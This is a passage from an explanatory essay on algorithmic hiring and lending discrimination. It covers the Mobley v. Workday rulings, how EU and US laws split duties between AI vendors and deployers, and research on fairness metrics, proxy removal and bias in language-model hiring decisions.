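Workday also argued that employers can switch its AI features off, and that the effects of some features would depend on each employer's existing staff. Lin answered that a common policy can have a discriminatory effect overall even if some parts of an organisation show none. She deferred deciding whether any disparity comes from Workday's algorithms or its customers' preferences.

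Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period, so the collective might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin wrote that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice." She suggested using applicants' graduation years as a proxy for age to find the people concerned.

### The 2026 rulings

In March 2026, Judge Lin held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees from practices with unequal effects, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

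Her order of 22 June drew attention because it concerned "proxy indicators" of disability. One applicant, Jill Hughes, alleges that hiring software can infer poor health from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives gaps in employment history as an example.

Lin let the claim continue without deciding whether relying on such indicators is discrimination. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that Workday had argued Hughes lacked permission to add these allegations, but Lin held that her earlier order had given it. She dismissed another applicant's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because that applicant had never asked to add it.

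In the June order, Lin also held that a vendor is directly liable under California law for its own part in regulated activities such as hiring. She followed a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court and rejected Workday's argument that an agent cannot be liable unless the employer it works for is liable. She allowed applicants from outside California to rely on the state's law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there.

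### Workday's defence

Workday denies the claims. It told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits", that it tests its products rigorously and that its tools make no hiring decisions. Blinding a system to protected traits does not rule out a disparity. The claim about hiring decisions is more important, because Lin's agency theory depends on what employers have actually delegated to Workday.

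On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse a separate request for nationwide classes of applicants alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both filings. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that two companies built the three features at issue using different training data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000.

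Some of Workday's arguments concern causation. The applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any inference from rejections alone, which most job applicants receive in large numbers. But it doesn't show the features are harmless, which would require comparing how older and younger applicants fared with and without them. Workday says the applicants' expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the applicants obtained do not include it.

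Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates against anyone.

Workday has tested its system for bias, but in May 2026 the court refused to give Mobley the data from those tests, Swisher reports. The court accepted that Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, which made it confidential, though Mobley might still obtain the underlying records. Law firms now advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing. A vendor can therefore learn how its system treats each group, while the people suing it have to prove this without its test results.

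### How statutes divide the duties

Legislators can assign duties in advance instead of waiting for a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has one developed and sells it under its own name, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Workday would usually be a provider, and its customers would be deployers. The Act's high-risk category includes systems that filter job applications, target job advertisements or assess people's creditworthiness.

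Most of the duties for these systems fall on the provider, which has to manage risks, examine its training data for bias, document the design, write instructions and correct faults. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and tell applicants that it is being used. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Lenders that score individuals' creditworthiness must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before using a system, but most private employers don't have to.

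Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties would begin to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for hiring and credit systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

American states have made very different choices:

| Law | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (as passed in 2024) | Developers and deployers | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination; deployers also assess impact | Attorney general |
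| Texas (from January 2026) | Developers and deployers | No AI intended to discriminate unlawfully; a disparity alone does not prove intent | Attorney general |
| Illinois (from January 2026) | Employers | No AI with discriminatory effects, and no zip codes as proxies | State agency and people harmed |
| California employment rules (from October 2025) | Employers and their agents | No discrimination through automated systems; four years of records | State agency and people harmed |

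Colorado legislators postponed the start of the state's AI law from February to June 2026 and kept debating whether to replace it. In December 2025 President Trump criticized the law in an executive order that also created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

California's rules define an agent much as Lin did, as someone who carries out an employer's traditional functions, including through software. They also treat a company's bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a claim or a defence. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

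### Duties to assess and liability to the applicant

A duty to assess or document a system is owed to the public, and an authority usually enforces it with fines. For most breaches of the AI Act, a provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A rejected applicant receives none of that money. She can complain to an authority under the Act and ask the deployer to explain a decision, but she has to rely on discrimination law for compensation.

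Other European rules do not fill this gap. The EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects without proof of fault, but its preamble says that discrimination alone does not trigger liability under it. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI.

A company can meet either kind of duty and fail the other. The vendor of the call centre's model could fully document the gap in the model's recommendations and sell the model anyway. Another vendor might keep no records but happen to sell a model that treats both groups alike. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. Employers don't have to fix any disparity the auditor finds,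 though publishing it may help someone sue.

Assessments help applicants most when they produce evidence that a court can use. Swisher proposes that before an organisation uses a system for important decisions, it should have to show a public authority what categories the system creates, how those categories relate to protected characteristics and what consequences they will have. Affected communities could comment, and a company could not keep the results confidential by having lawyers run the tests.

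Swisher suggests that governments unwilling to require assessments reward voluntary ones by letting companies use them in their defence. That could encourage testing, but treating a completed assessment as a full defence would be dangerous. A company would then avoid liability through an assessment it had paid for, and an applicant whom the model wrongly rejected would have no remedy.

### Where to put the burden

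Developers, vendors and deployers differ in what they can control and what they know:

| | Developer | Vendor | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Target, features and training | Testing before sale, default settings, warnings | Whether to use the system, the cut-off, how far staff rely on it |
| Knows | How the model works | How it performs across customers, if contracts allow | The job, its own applicants and how recruits perform |
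| Gains | Fees | Fees from many customers | Cheaper and faster decisions |
| Can pay | Varies; may be a small start-up | Often the best able | Varies from a corner shop to a multinational |

The best way to decide who should fix a system is to look at who controls each part of it. Only the developer can change the target, and only the call centre can find out why members of B resign. If a law put every duty on one of them, that party would have to fix things it cannot change.

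If responsibility follows knowledge of the system, it falls on the vendor more often than legislators assume. Swisher would make deployers justify their systems because they have access to the design, the training data and the measures of performance. That is true of a bank that builds its own model, but a call centre that subscribes to a vendor's software may have none of these. Vendors can also lack information. Workday's contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data without a court order. A vendor with such contracts would need its customers' permission to test properly for disparities.

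All three companies benefit, so benefit alone is not enough to decide which of them should be liable, but it explains why an employer should pay something even if it trusted its vendor in good faith. Ability to pay is a weak reason to hold anyone liable, but it matters once a court has found several companies liable, because a claimant who could recover only from a bankrupt start-up would get no money.

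For compensation, these considerations favour letting the applicant claim the whole amount from either the deployer or a vendor that helped make the decision. The two could then divide the cost according to what each contributed. The applicant knows which employer rejected her but rarely knows who built its software, so she should not have to work out their contracts first. Some Americans already sue deployers. Swisher cites cases against Sirius XM, over hiring software from the vendor iCIMS, and against the insurer State Farm, over claims-processing software.

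A vendor might object that this makes it pay for its customers' mistakes. The call centre should bear most of the cost if it caused most of the disparity by raising the cut-off far above the level the vendor recommended. Lin's spreadsheet example protects a vendor whose software only carries out the customer's instructions. It would be harder to justify protecting a vendor that advertises its software's recommendations but denies in court that it makes any.

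Blame depends on what particular people knew, what they could have found out and what they did about it, so a statute cannot allocate it in advance.

### When two hundred employers share a vendor

Suppose 200 employers use the same model, and each has 50 applicants a year from group A and 50 from group B. The model recommends 60 per cent of A and 50 per cent of B, so a typical employer sees it recommend 30 people from A and 25 from B. The ratio of 0.83 is above the four-fifths threshold, and a gap at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time even if the model treated the groups identically.

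The vendor's totals are 6,000 out of 10,000 and 5,000 out of 10,000, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. A vendor that pooled its customers' results would almost certainly notice it, but an employer that carefully checked its own results would have no good reason to suspect a problem. Calling the employers negligent for missing the disparity in their own figures would be unfair, though they could have asked for the vendor's totals before buying.

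The cost of fixing the model is another reason to hold the vendor liable. Suppose that retraining it would cost $2 million, and that without retraining, each of 200 employers can expect to pay $50,000 in claims. Retraining is worthwhile because the claims total $10 million, but no employer would spend $2 million to save $50,000. A vendor that had to pay the claims would retrain the model. In theory, the employers could get the same result by requiring the vendor to cover their losses, but a small call centre usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract.

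The case for holding the vendor responsible is less simple if it trains a separate model for each customer, as pymetrics did. If the models favoured A by ten points at half of the employers and B by ten points at the other half, the vendor's totals would show no gap. The vendor could still notice that the gaps varied more between employers than chance would explain, but with 100 applicants per employer it could not identify the affected employers with confidence. Each employer would have to examine how its own staff had shaped its model, and the vendor would have to tell employers to do this.

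Workday says its case is like this one because its customers use different settings, while Mobley says a common component disadvantages older applicants everywhere. Which side is right will affect both what the 15,000 can prove and who should pay. If Lin breaks up the collective, they would have to sue individually, and someone with a handful of rejections would find it even harder than a single employer would to detect a pattern across hundreds of companies.

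## What this implies for specifying objectives

The lender that refuses everyone in South told its system to maximize profit and nothing else. That instruction permits any use of a feature that raises profit, even if the feature works only by revealing group membership. To change this, the lender could put a price on the disparity. Write h for a lending rule, Π(h) for its expected profit and D(h) for the gap between the two groups' approval rates, in percentage points. The lender would then maximize

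Π(h) − λ · D(h)

where λ is the profit it would give up to narrow the gap by one point. Leaving out the second term has exactly the same effect as setting λ to zero.

### Whether silence is a choice

Suppose the lender could accept some applicants from South by lottery:

| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone in South | 82% | 11% | $4,000 |
| Accept 72% of applicants from South | 95% | 75% | $1,850 |
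| Accept everyone | 100% | 100% | $1,000 |

Closing the 71-point gap costs $3,000, or about $42 a point. By refusing everyone in South, the lender acts as if a point were worth less than that. Its managers may never have considered the question, so we can't infer that they hold this view. But they chose the objective and could have looked up who lives in each district, so it is fair to ask them to justify leaving the term out.

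Some people would rather leave the objective alone and correct disparities through law or social policy. They argue that choosing λ means deciding what equality between groups is worth, which engineers have no mandate to do. A lender that gives up $3,000 may also lose business to one that doesn't. If members of B default more often because they have less family money, grants would address the cause, while extra loans might bankrupt some of them.

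The arguments against correcting a disparity are strongest when the correction is expensive. They are weak when another model would earn the same profit with a smaller gap between groups. They also don't justify a badly chosen target, because the designer has to choose some target anyway.

The law strongly influences whether companies look for disparities at all. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists about how American lenders test their models for discrimination. The lenders covered by fair lending law all had teams for this work, mainly because regulators inspected them. "They do it because they're afraid of regulation", one specialist said. It would be sensible to hold designers responsible for disparities they could avoid at little cost, and to let legislators decide how much more companies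 must spend on reducing disparities.

### Changing the target or pricing the disparity

Sometimes the best correction is to change what the model predicts. If Y is the recorded outcome and Y′ is a better measure of what the organisation wants, the developer minimizes E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y′)] instead of E[ℓ(Ŷ, Y)]. The hospital software improved when researchers had it predict chronic conditions instead of spending. The developer has to collect data on Y′, and the new model will usually predict Y less well. Changing the target would not help the lender, because repayment is already the outcome it wants.

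A designer can also set a limit on the disparity instead of a price:

minimize L(h) subject to D(h) ≤ ε

L(h) is the model's average loss, and ε is the largest gap the designer will accept. A penalty sets a price, λ, on each point of the gap but doesn't limit the gap, while a constraint limits the gap to ε without setting a price. The results can differ sharply. With λ at $41 a point, the lender would still refuse everyone in South, and at $44 it would accept everyone. A limit of 20 points would produce the lottery in the table.

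Neither formula distinguishes the group version of the example from the district version, because profits and approval rates are the same in both. In the district version, the lender could earn more and narrow the gap by asking applicants where they work, if asking is cheap. No penalty can lead a system to that solution while district is its only feature. A designer who adds a penalty and stops there may therefore lose profit and still get a worse result than better data would give.

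### Removing what a feature reveals

Developers who worry about a proxy usually delete it and lose whatever else it predicts. The November 2026 paper *Now You See Me Now You Don't* proposes altering the feature instead. Its test looks for any range of values in which members of a group are heavily concentrated. A feature X is a proxy for membership of a group (Z = 1) if

max P(Z = 1 | X) ≥ T, where T = Kπ / (1 − π + Kπ)

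Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and K is the strength of evidence the developer requires, measured as the factor by which a value of X must multiply the odds that someone belongs to the group. Because T depends on π, the test requires equally strong evidence for small and large groups.

The developer has to choose K, and the choice can decide whether a feature counts as a proxy. Group B makes up 45 per cent of the lender's applicants and 80 per cent of those in the South district. District counts as a proxy for B if K is 3, which sets the threshold at 71 per cent, but not if K is 19, which sets it at 94 per cent.

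Once the test has flagged a feature, a second model adjusts each person's value:

x′ = x + g(other features)

The developer trains the function g to reduce the concentration of group members while changing the values as little as possible. The developer needs group labels to train g but not to use it.

On artificial data, the adjustment reduced the highest concentration by 35 to 72 per cent. For features that predicted the target well, it preserved 68 to 90 per cent of the accuracy that deleting them would have lost. The paper also tested a model that predicts which Californians earn more than $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to be in it. Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. Three of the adjusted versions that reduced the concentration avoided 51 to 89 per cent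 of that loss.

These differences in accuracy are small. The test also examines one feature at a time, so it misses features that reveal a person's group only in combination, and making a feature less revealing doesn't guarantee a smaller disparity. The paper's author works for the lending company Upstart, which funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods.

### Searching among equally accurate models

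Training is partly random, for example in which records the computer uses. Developers who train a model several times can get versions that are equally accurate overall but make different mistakes, and they can choose the one with the smallest disparity between groups.

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves that accuracy and equal approval rates inevitably conflict only in models that are already extremely accurate, not in all models, as some companies claim. In the lender example, a lender that could see the future would accept exactly the 1,710 people who will repay and earn $25,650. It would approve 90 per cent of A and 80 per cent of B. It could equalize the rates by refusing 110 of these borrowers from A, which would reduce its earnings by $1,650 to $24,000. The conflict is therefore unavoidable only for a lender earning more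 than $24,000, and the actual lender earns $4,000.

The proof shows that better decisions exist, but a lender may not be able to find them with the information it has. To see how well a search works in practice, Laufer and his co-authors repeatedly trained 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest disparity on one set of records and tested it on another. On US census data, this reduced the disparity by an average of 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the type of model. Usefulness rose slightly for one type and fell significantly for another. On a much smaller German credit dataset, they found no significant reduction in disparity.

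*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) reports more variation. The highest and lowest disparities among retrained models were often about 20 per cent apart, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 per cent. But a developer would gain less than that range suggests, because most models fall between those extremes and a model that looks best on one sample may do worse on the next.

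Critics of such searches ask when a company may stop. Hays and colleagues suggest that it can stop after training t models if

E[Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁] ≤ c / b

Dₜ is the disparity of the best model so far, c is the cost of training another, and b is the value the company places on reducing the disparity by one unit. Their method calculates an upper limit on the left-hand side, so a company could show a court that more searching would probably achieve little. In their tests, after about 60 models, each new one brought only a tiny improvement. They trained roughly four million models at an estimated cost of $165. Commercial models use far more data, so they would cost more to train and would probably vary less.

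Many lenders search less thoroughly than this. Most of those who described their methods to Black and colleagues remove one feature at a time and retrain the model. This achieves little when other features can replace the missing one. A few train thousands of versions of the model and accept a loss of 1 or 2 per cent in performance.

Even when a search finds a less discriminatory model, managers may reject it. Some modellers refused any alternative that scored below 0.5 on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from other borrowers, even one that scored 0.49. One interviewee noted that the same companies let a model's performance decline by 2.5 or 5 per cent before they retrain it. It is hard to justify accepting a loss of that size through neglect while rejecting one that would reduce a disparity.

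### Why "be fair" is not a complete instruction

All these methods need a measure of disparity, and the common measures conflict. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that shows why, in a study of software that predicts reoffending:

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

- p is the *base rate*, the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of people labelled high-risk who do reoffend.
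- FNR, the *false-negative rate*, is the share of reoffenders whom the software fails to label.
- FPR, the *false-positive rate*, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the software labels high-risk anyway.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 defendants, with base rates of 50 and 20 per cent. For both groups, the software has a positive predictive value of 0.8 and a false negative rate of 0.2.

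| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high-risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high-risk | 100 | 40 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the software misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But 20 per cent of the people who will not reoffend get the label in one group, compared with 5 per cent in the other. If a more accurate model were available, the developer could reduce the 20 per cent to 5 per cent while still catching 400 reoffenders. But a label would then be right 94 per cent of the time in that group and 80 per cent in the other. All three measures can be equal across the groups only if the base rates are equal or the software never wrongly labels anyone high-risk.

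The software also labels half of one group high-risk and a fifth of the other, so it fails a third possible standard, equal selection rates. A developer told only to "be fair" would still have to choose among these standards. A defendant who will not reoffend has reason to care most about the false-positive rate, while a judge may care more about whether the label is reliable.

The standards also differ in how they treat past inequality. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, call some metrics *bias preserving* and others *bias transforming*. Equal error rates are bias preserving, because a model that reproduced every recorded outcome would make no errors in either group and so would pass. Equal selection rates are bias transforming, because the same model would fail if the recorded outcomes were unequal between the groups.

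England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set grades when the pandemic stopped exams in 2020. It matched each school's grades to the school's past results, so strong pupils at weaker schools got lower marks than they deserved. This affected poorer and ethnic minority pupils most. Yet the algorithm worked when judged by how well it reproduced past patterns.

Wachter and her co-authors argue that EU non-discrimination law is meant to change unequal conditions, not just to avoid adding to them. They conclude that an organisation using a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the disparities that remain, and they recommend bias-transforming metrics instead. Their argument is especially strong when the records are unreliable. If biased loan officers were quicker to record members of B as in default, a test of error rates would use those biased records as the ground truth.

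The case for requiring equal rates of favourable decisions across groups is weaker when the records are accurate and a favourable decision can do harm. Equal approval rates could mean lending to more people who will default. Lenders sometimes go to the opposite extreme. A lawyer at one institution told Black and colleagues that it considers a model low-risk if its predictions do not widen the historical gap in default rates between groups. That approach does not require finding out what caused the gap.

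### Correcting for a trait without knowing it

A developer who doesn't know anyone's group cannot calculate D(h), compare error rates, or train the adjustment to a proxy. Blinding therefore makes a disparity harder to detect and correct.

American lenders get around this by estimating race from surnames and addresses, but many keep the estimates away from the people who build the models. One team develops a model and another tests it. If the test goes badly, the developers may hear only that they must change the model. One lender gives its developers a tool that reports disparities but limits how often they can use it, because someone who ran it 150 times could work out the demographic information. This separation frustrated several interviewees, and one left a job partly because of it.

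Many lenders avoid the more effective methods of reducing a disparity because they fear that using race to do so would itself be disparate treatment. *Ricci*, the case about New Haven's discarded exam results, gives them some reason to worry. Many researchers distinguish using race to decide on an application from using it during training to choose a rule that ignores race. Under such a rule, two applicants with the same file get the same decision, whatever their race. But critics can answer that race still influenced which rule the lender adopted, and courts have not settled whether that is lawful.

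Black and colleagues did their interviews before the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau changed its credit rules in 2026 to exclude discrimination claims based on effects. Lenders now have less reason to take the legal risk of testing.

The EU's AI Act deals with the problem more directly. Article 10(5), as adopted in 2024, lets the provider of a high-risk system use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share them with other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

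This permission covers the vendor of a hiring model but not an employer that only uses it, although the employer is the one in contact with applicants. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the permission to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. Permission to use the data also does not settle which disparity to correct or how far a correction may treat individuals differently.

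### Asking a language model to be fair

An employer that rents a language model usually cannot add a penalty to the model's training, but it can give the model instructions, such as not to consider race or sex.

In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) told seven models from 2023 and early 2024 to uphold the hiring company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion and to evaluate everyone without bias. They also asked the models for reasons. Neither approach reliably reduced the differences in how the models treated men and women. Asking for reasons also made the models up to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone.

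Anti-bias instructions seemed to work better in some other tests, until researchers made the task more realistic. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four such instructions on leading models of the time. With short, simple prompts, racial gaps almost vanished. When the researchers added a company's name, location and description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

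The models' explanations did not reveal the discrimination. Karvonen and Marks examined one model's explanations for 63 résumés on which changing the applicant's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision, and none mentioned either trait. An employer that checks only the stated reasons would miss it.

Karvonen and Marks then tried changing the models internally. As a language model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers, called *activations*. The researchers compared the average activations for Black and white applicants, and for men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

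v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − m)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (a vector of length one), ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along u, and m is the midpoint.

The change reduced every gap the researchers tested to below 2.5 points, and most to below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race on a résumé was a historically Black college. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. The method requires access to a model's internal workings, so the researchers could use it only on open models. They tested only for gaps between Black and white applicants and between men and women. A developer would have to find other directions for age or disability.

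Other tests suggest that gaps like these depend on the setting. Karvonen and Marks mostly left out detailed job descriptions, but *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), which examined caste and gender in India, found little or no average bias when models had a clear description to match against. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) found no statistically significant racial hiring gap in any individual model after correcting for multiple tests, and concluded that the format of an audit can matter as much as the applicants' demographics. But changing the format does not remove every gap. When Bone and colleagues asked models to rate applicants one at a time instead of choosing between two, post-training still lowered the ratings of older applicants.

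A model can also make equal decisions across demographic groups while distinguishing between them internally. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that changing a model's internal representation of expertise changed its hiring decisions. Hiring rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but the paper concludes that behavioural tests often understate the distinctions a model has learned.

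Developers' efforts to make models fairer seem to have reversed some biases. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured white applicants by 2.1 percentage points. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

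Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Among otherwise identical applicants, post-trained models chose women 13 per cent more often than men and Black applicants 8 per cent more often than white ones, but chose disabled applicants 6 per cent less often than others. Across ten pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training enlarged all three differences. In one model's safety training data, examples supporting equality for disabled people were 34 per cent rarer than examples supporting gender equality and 40 per cent rarer than those supporting racial equality. That may explain the disability result, though the researchers did not retrain a model on different examples to check.

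Bone and colleagues found no consistent effect of post-training on racial gaps. This may be because they used names to suggest race, while Wang's team stated it outright.

A model can also favour a group in one decision and disadvantage it in another, so an employer that audited only hiring decisions would miss a bias in pay. The models that Gerszberg's team tested were more likely to hire women, but most recommended lower pay for them. For *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues created male and female versions of 2,484 résumés, keeping the work history, education and skills the same in both versions. All five models tested, most of them older, estimated salaries 1 to 2.8 per cent higher on average for the male versions. Some of that gap came from stereotyped descriptions that the researchers had added, such as "technical" for men and "understanding" for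 women. In further tests on 300 résumés with the same descriptions for both sexes, three of four models still estimated higher salaries for men when acting as an ordinary recruiter.

### Whether proportionality fits in a formula

Part of the European proportionality test resembles an optimization problem. Let h₀ be the most accurate model a company has found, and τ the extra loss it is willing to accept. To check whether h₀ is necessary, the company could

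minimize D(h) subject to L(h) ≤ L(h₀) + τ

If another model has a much smaller disparity and stays within the limit, the company will struggle to show that it needs h₀.

But the formula starts from a loss function, so using it assumes that the target serves a legitimate aim. It also compares only the models the company has thought of training, which leaves out options such as the lender asking applicants where they work, or the call centre finding out why members of B resign. Its result is the same whether district predicts repayment within each group or only reveals group membership, a difference that could decide the case in court.

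Someone also has to choose τ. Being denied a home loan is worse than being denied a holiday loan, so a lender should give up more profit to avoid a disparity in home loans. A legislature could set a different limit for each kind of decision, but any fixed number would be too strict for some companies and too lenient for others. The lenders that Black and colleagues studied usually chose the limit through negotiation between departments, though some interviewees wanted regulators to give them a number.

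Laufer and colleagues show that no purely numerical definition of a less discriminatory algorithm works. If no two applicants are identical, a rule can store the correct decision for everyone in a company's old records and accept everyone who applied later. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no disparity among the later applicants, but it would be useless for future applicants. To exclude such rules, a court has to judge whether a proposed model can reasonably be expected to work in future.

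Proportionality therefore cannot be written entirely into an objective, but a formula can still make the judgement easier to examine. A company could record which measure of disparity it chose, how many models it compared and what loss it was willing to accept. Hays and colleagues point out that an outsider can use the record of a search to estimate how much the company valued reducing the disparity when it stopped. A court could then ask the lender why it valued reducing the gap by a point at less than $42, and the lender would have to give a reason other than that nobody had instructed the system to consider the disparity.
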